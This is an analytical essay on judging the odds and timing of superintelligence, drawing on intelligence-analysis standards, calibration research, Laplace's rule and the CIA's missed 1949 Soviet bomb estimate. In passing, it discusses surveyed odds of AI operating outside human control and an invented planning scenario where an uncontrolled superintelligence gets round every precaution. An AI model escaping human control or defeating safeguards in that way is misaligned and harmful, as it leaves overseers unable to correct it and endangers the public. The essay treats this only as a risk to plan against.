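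The name of the institute's project, the AI Risk Barometer, refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to consider the odds that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Shanahan and Reiner wanted a similar number for AI. Compton's colleagues could calculate how fast nuclear reactions would release heat and how fast the air would lose it, but the respondents had nothing comparable to calculate with. The median of 33 per cent is therefore a summary of opinions, and those opinions varied widely, with half of the answers below 15 or above 75 per cent.

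### Are security officials good at judging odds?

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested how well security officials estimate probabilities. Nearly 2,000 officials from over 40 NATO members and partner countries made more than 60,000 estimates of the chances that statements about international affairs were true. Friedman compared their estimates with the facts.

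The officials in Friedman's study were badly overconfident. Of every 100 statements they considered 90 per cent likely to be true, fewer than 60 were true. They were also biased towards accepting statements as true. Two minutes of training noticeably improved their estimates.

Nobody can yet score the answers about AI this way, because the dates have not arrived. Friedman's officials also answered questions from many fields, while most of the American respondents specialise in AI. Specialists may judge their own subject better, or may just be more certain about it.

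His results still suggest caution about the survey's date ranges for AGI. Each respondent gave three dates, by which they thought AGI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. If a respondent's range is reliable, AGI has about an 80 per cent chance of arriving between the first and last dates. If these respondents are as overconfident as Friedman's officials, their ranges are too narrow, and AGI could arrive well before or well after most of them. Overconfidence of this kind doesn't indicate which is more likely, so a planner could not correct for it by moving all the dates in one direction.

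A median of 33 per cent for loss of control is not overconfident in itself, but the bias towards accepting statements could have raised it, because the question concerned AI operating outside human control. The institute could check this in a future survey by asking half the respondents for the chance that AI will stay under control for ten years. If that half answered 75 per cent and the other half still answered 33, the two figures would add up to 108 per cent, and at least eight points would have come from the wording or from chance differences between the groups.

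## Why is superintelligence so hard to assess?

Intelligence agencies have struggled for decades with the overconfidence that Friedman measured, and they have written rules to limit it. The American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must describe how good their sources are, including any motive or bias, and distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgements. They must also consider other explanations and, where appropriate, name indicators, developments that would change a judgement if detected.

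Under the directive, likelihood is the chance that something will happen, while confidence depends on how good the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate are. Someone who has seen a coin land heads about 500 times in 1,000 tosses can put the chance of heads at 50 per cent with high confidence. Someone who picks up an oddly bent coin might also say 50 per cent, but with low confidence, because ten tosses could change the estimate a lot. ODNI forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since a reader could easily take "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

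The rules followed the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the American invasion. The estimate contained unexplained confidence language, according to the National Intelligence University. That estimate and the attacks of September 2001 led Congress to require, in 2004, that the agencies check how well their reports expressed uncertainty. The agencies set their standards in 2007, and the director approved them again in June 2023, according to the government's page on *IC Analytic Standards*.

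### Words for odds

Vague wording is an older problem in intelligence analysis. In March 1951, American analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalls telling a senior State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

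Kent drew up a table of five terms but gave up on making it compulsory, partly because colleagues he called "poets" thought it gave language a false precision. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. Directive 203 eventually made a similar table binding.

| Chance | Term in Directive 203 | Kent's nearest term |
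|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Almost certainly not (2–12%) |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | No separate term |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Probably not (20–40%) |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Chances about even (40–60%) |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable (63–87%) |
| 80–95% | Very likely | No separate term |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Almost certain (87–99%) |

Kent also sorted statements by what an analyst could know, using the example of an airfield in an aerial photograph. The length of the runway is close to a fact, because the camera recorded it. The claim that the airfield is military is a judgement from evidence, such as the aircraft parked there. It may be impossible to know whether its owners will lengthen the runway, because they may not have decided. Most claims about superintelligence are even harder to assess, because analysts know how governments use airfields, but nobody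 has any experience of how a government would use a superintelligence.

Kent wanted analysts to call an important matter "possible", with no added adjective, when they had no basis for giving odds. He hoped this would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but warned that it would stop working if analysts also used the word for trivial matters.

### One claim, rewritten

A common claim in the debate is that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world. An analyst who applied the directive to China would have to write something like this:

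> If China builds a superintelligence by 2035, it will [likelihood term] be able to force every other nuclear power to accept its terms within two years. We have low confidence in this judgement because no superintelligence exists and no source has told us what one could do to nuclear forces. We assume that China would control the superintelligence, keep its lead for two years, and be able to find nearly all of its rivals' missile submarines. If any of these assumptions is wrong, China would probably remain deterred. We would raise our estimate if sea trials repeatedly located quiet submarines.

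The rewritten version is less exciting, but a critic can now attack each part of it. The original left out the condition that somebody builds the machine, gave no date, and didn't define "rule". It also left unstated the assumption about submarines, on which most of the argument depends.

The analyst still has no good way to choose a likelihood term. If each of the three assumptions had a 60 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be about 22 per cent, which is "unlikely". At 80 per cent each, it would be 51 per cent, a "roughly even chance", and at 90 per cent each, 73 per cent, which is "likely". Nobody has the evidence to choose between 60 and 90 per cent for any of the assumptions, so equally defensible guesses could lead to any of these terms. Writing "likely" and adding that confidence is low would technically comply with the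 directive, but many readers would remember only "likely".

Kent would write that China could "possibly" do this, without giving odds. But ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and an agency that called everything "possible" would be useless to its readers. A reasonable compromise is to call the whole claim "possible" and give odds for the parts that have some evidence, such as whether open Chinese models will match today's best American ones within a year.

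### Nothing to count

An insurer can estimate next year's house fires by counting past ones. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so an analyst can count only the years in which it did not happen. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. If something has not happened in n years, and if every possible annual chance seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance that it happens in the next m years is:

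m / (n + m + 1)

The result depends heavily on when the counting starts.

| Counting starts in | Years without a superintelligence | Chance in the next ten years | Term in Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field | 70 | 12% | Very unlikely |
| 2012, when deep learning began to win image-recognition contests | 14 | 40% | Unlikely |
| 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | 4 | 67% | Likely |

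All three starting points are defensible. Someone who thinks superintelligence needs ideas nobody has had yet might count from 1956, while someone who thinks language models are the right route would count from much later. The formula's result therefore reflects the opinion the analyst started with. METR's time horizons offer something more useful to count, but its tasks are now too easy for the newest models.

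Changes in definition make estimates hard to compare. ODNI requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier published ones. Suppose a 2025 assessment had called Chinese superintelligence by 2030 "very unlikely", and a 2027 assessment called Chinese "Super Intelligence" by 2030 "almost certain". The second judgement would already be true under the definition in Executive Order 14434, because China has AI, but a careless reader would think the agencies had discovered something alarming.

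### Company secrets and state secrets

A few companies hold the best evidence about how fast AI is improving. METR had to leave most of its strongest evidence about Anthropic out of its public report, so even well-informed readers cannot check the conclusion. American intelligence analysts are in an unusual position because the law restricts spying on American companies. In some ways, the agencies can investigate a laboratory in Beijing more freely than one in San Francisco that may be further ahead. They can ask the American company for information, but the company chooses what to share unless a law compels it to answer.

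Governments also keep their own assessments secret, often for decades. The CIA did not release an October 1949 memorandum on the Soviet atomic programme until 1998. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, found that 59 years after the first Soviet test, the CIA was still withholding much of its material on it (Burr, 2009). Officials had also withdrawn some documents that researchers had already read. If a secret American assessment of superintelligence exists, the public might not see it until the 2070s.

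The absence of a public assessment is weak evidence that no assessment exists. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the government has a secret one. If a secret assessment had a 10 per cent chance of leaving a public trace, finding no trace would lower the reader's estimate only to about 47 per cent. If it had an 80 per cent chance, the estimate would fall to about 17 per cent. The 10 per cent figure seems more realistic for a classified annex, and the 80 per cent figure for a large programme that needs its own budget.

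A lack of published research is better evidence of secret work when it begins suddenly. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Leading AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves for commercial reasons, so a spy could learn less from a similar change today.

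### Could it do anything at all?

Some writers assume that a superintelligence would have whatever ability their argument requires. If a critic objects that nobody could find every missile submarine, they reply that a superintelligence would think of a way. They could give the same reply about any defence, so no evidence could count against the argument. Such an argument could not meet ODNI's standards, because its author could not name an indicator that would weaken it.

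The best counter-argument is that intelligence is limited by computation, data and the speed of physical experiments. Some calculations are too long for any machine. A common type of encryption key has 128 binary digits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Greater intelligence does not shorten this kind of search much unless the encryption has a flaw. Geist's doubts about finding every missile launcher also rest on calculations that grow too large.

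Missing data can be just as restrictive. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every two days, instruments 1,000 times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly 1,000. Predicting what people will do is a different problem. If a president has not decided whether to retaliate, as in Kent's example of the runway, even a superintelligence has no decision to discover, although it might estimate the odds better than anyone else.

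Experiments take time however quickly the experimenter thinks. If a fraction f of a project is thinking and AI makes the thinking k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

A ten-year weapons programme might spend six years on design and analysis and four on building and testing. If AI made the design and analysis 100 times faster, the programme would still take just over four years. DeepMind's AlphaFold shows how AI depends on experiments. It predicts the shapes of proteins very quickly, but it learned to do so from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades.

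These limits leave plenty of room above human ability, although they rule out a machine that can do anything. Hackers rarely guess a 128-bit key, because tricking somebody into revealing it is easier, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at that. It might not need to predict an enemy's decision if it could react within a second. It might also design better experiments and so need fewer. If it halved the building and testing in the example, the programme would take about two years instead of ten, which could be a decisive lead. Nobody knows how far people are from the best possible performance in most fields of military interest.

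Analysts can still use the limits to break a claim into parts. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence will find every submarine should explain what it would have to calculate, what sensors would supply the data and which trials it would have to run at sea. Sceptics should likewise name the obstacle they expect, because saying that a superintelligence would surely meet some obstacle is no better than saying that it would surely find a way round.

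### Who gains from the answer?

ODNI asks analysts to consider a source's motive, and almost everyone who knows much about superintelligence has one. AI companies attract investors by describing how powerful their next models will be, but may attract regulators if they describe the dangers. Contractors gain when the government decides to race. The US-China commission's plan would give them multi-year contracts, and Scale AI, whose founder co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, has had Pentagon contracts. Campaigners need the public to believe in the danger. Intelligence agencies and research institutes can expect more money if the subject seems urgent.

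A claim can be true even if its source has a motive for making it. Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace might be sincere and correct even if it would also help Anthropic by holding back its competitors. A statement's value as evidence depends on whether the source would have made it if the facts were different. If a company would announce that superintelligence was near whatever its engineers had found, the announcement is not evidence. If the company would make the announcement three times as often when it was true than when it was false, the announcement is modest evidence. A detailed result that outsiders can repeat, such as AISI's test of a model on a simulated network, is much stronger evidence because they don't have to trust the company.

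Shared funding is another problem. Donors who worry about catastrophic AI risk support both the survey of security specialists and RAND's AGI exercises. The research may be honest, but funders influence which questions researchers study. If a reader finds ten reports on rogue AI and one on slow adoption, the imbalance may reflect donors' interests as much as the relative size of the two dangers.

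The directive also forbids analysts to shape their judgements to support a particular policy. Jay Clayton's two roles will make it hard for him to show that he has followed this rule.

### The bomb that arrived four years early

American estimates of the Soviet atomic programme are a useful test of how well analysts can forecast a rival's technology. The American analysts had an easier task than anyone who studies superintelligence, because the United States had already built an atomic bomb.

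| Date of estimate | Judgement about the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| July 1949 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane with special filters picked up radioactive dust over the northern Pacific. On 20 September, CIA analysts repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The same day, Vannevar Bush and other leading scientists wrote to the head of the Air Force in a letter accompanying the report that a bomb had gone off, and supported its finding. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) dates the mid-1953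 estimate's last appearance to 24 August, but Burr cites the September memorandum, which the CIA (1994) included in a collection of documents from the Truman years.

The analysts based their timetable on the American wartime project and did not account for what the Soviets had learned from spies and captured German scientists. They also trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had very little rich uranium ore. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a July 1948 memorandum to Truman from the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, added that slow progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947. That may have been true, but it made a Soviet bomb seem further off than it was.

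Better evidence was available by January 1947. An informant had reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, more than 70 times American production. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was in making uranium metal. In June 1947 the CIA's analysts recognised that the shipments pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, but they concluded that known Soviet ore reserves could not support such a project. They did not question their belief about the ore, though the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

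Steury notes that the analysts set out their assumptions and qualified their judgements heavily, as Directive 203 now requires. But they had not decided beforehand what evidence would make them abandon the assumption about uranium, so they explained the calcium away. A State Department note on the July 1949 estimate recorded "not even low grade rumors" of graphite pure enough for a reactor. The analysts still allowed for a graphite reactor in their earliest date, which was sensible, because the Soviets' first plutonium reactor used graphite.

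Hillenkoetter told Congress that October that the error was only "a few months". He was presumably counting from mid-1950, a date that his own memorandum had called "remotely possible". Measured against the most probable date, the error was nearly four years. Forecasters who give several dates, including for AGI, should therefore say in advance which one their forecast should be judged against. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), written eight days after his testimony, at least acknowledged that the test contrasted with the July estimate.

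The case suggests that analysts can be badly wrong about a rival even when they understand the technology and have good informants. The estimates also became more precise but less accurate between 1946 and 1948, so more work does not always help. An American analyst could repeat the mistake about uranium by assuming that China must follow the same route to advanced AI as American companies, or that export controls on chips have closed that route.

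The Soviet atomic bomb is a better comparison for the second country to build a superintelligence than for the first. The Soviets knew that an atomic bomb would work because America had used two, whereas nobody knows whether or how a superintelligence can be built. The comparison therefore does not support the conclusion that superintelligence will arrive early. Analysts have also overestimated other countries' weapons. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States, but the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, analysts credited its government with weapons that inspectors never found.

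An atomic test also leaves dust that an aircraft can collect. A superintelligence could finish training inside an ordinary data centre and leave nothing similar to detect, so a wrong estimate might go uncorrected for much longer than three weeks.

### Planning without a probability

A government does not always need to know how likely superintelligence is before it acts. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes robust decision making, a method for cases of deep uncertainty. The people involved agree on their aims, test a proposed decision against many plausible futures, look for those in which it fails, and revise it. They want a plan that works tolerably well in most futures, even if it is not the best for any of them. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models of the problem and changing the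 plan as people learn more.

In an invented example, a government is considering whether to spend $10 billion so that hospitals, power grids and water companies can run for a month without the internet. Its analysts estimate the losses from attacks in four possible futures, in billions of dollars.

| Future | Losses without the policy | Losses with the policy, including its cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
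| AI progress stalls | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| AI gets much better at hacking but people still direct it | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| A rival state controls a superintelligence | 400 | 395 | +5 |
| Nobody controls a superintelligence | 1,000 | 1,010 | −10 |

The policy does best in the second future, which needs no superintelligence. In the fourth, the analysts assume pessimistically that the machine gets round every precaution, so the government just loses its $10 billion. Let q be the chance of the second future, and give all the remaining probability to the fourth, where the policy does worst. The policy is still worthwhile if:

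50q > 10(1 − q)

This is true whenever q is more than one in six. A minister who is confident that q is that high can approve the policy without any view on when superintelligence will arrive.

The analysts would then look for what could make the policy fail. If working offline prevented $20 billion of losses in the second future instead of $60 billion, the net gain would fall to $10 billion and q would have to exceed 50 per cent. The decision therefore depends mostly on how well a hospital works offline, which engineers can test by disconnecting one. The government could also start with hospitals and add power grids only if AI hacking keeps improving. A LessWrong forum post, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, proposes this kind of adaptation on a much larger scale, using software that tests AI policies in thousands of scenarios.

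Thousands of scenarios are less impressive if they all come from one model, because an error in the model will affect them all. The method also tends to favour modest policies that few people oppose. It suits Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout Strategy well, because they want measures that prevent disaster whatever course AGI takes. It is much less helpful for deciding whether to race or pause. The Canadian workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* listed both national decline from adopting AI too slowly and people losing their place in decisions because institutions adopt it too much. Changing the speed of adoption to reduce one danger will often increase the other, so somebody still has to judge which is more likely or would be worse.

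### Indicators and impossibility

Plans that change over time need indicators to show when to change them. A good indicator is much more likely to appear if the suspected danger is real than if it isn't. An analyst in 1947 who put the odds of a large Soviet reactor programme at 1 to 4, and thought the calcium shipments 50 times as likely with such a programme as without one, would have raised the odds to 50 to 4, a probability of about 93 per cent. A big order for AI chips is much less informative, because a company that runs chatbots needs them too. If the order were 1.5 times as likely with a superintelligence project as without one, odds of 1 to 4 would rise to 1.5 to 4, or about 27 per cent.

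Better indicators of superintelligence would include an AI completing long research projects in several unrelated sciences without help, or correctly predicting the results of experiments nobody had run. Both would test the breadth that Bostrom's definition requires, which programming scores cannot do. Analysts should also write down beforehand how far each indicator would move their estimate, so that they cannot explain it away as their predecessors did with the calcium.

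The consequences of a false alarm also matter. Dust from the Soviet test set off the 112th alert of the American detection system, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. The Air Force could tolerate that many false alarms because it responded to an alert by collecting and checking more evidence. A state that followed MAIM could not tolerate as many if it sabotaged a data centre after each alert.

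Analysts can also try to rule outcomes out, which is often easier than estimating their probability because one firm obstacle is enough. RAND's extinction study took this approach to nuclear war, where the number of existing warheads sets a limit however clever the attacker is. In the CIA's uranium estimate, analysts likewise thought that a shortage of ore ruled out an early Soviet bomb. Their logic was sound, but they based the limit on an incomplete survey of Soviet geology. Any argument that a chip shortage rules out an early Chinese superintelligence similarly depends on how complete the count of chips is.
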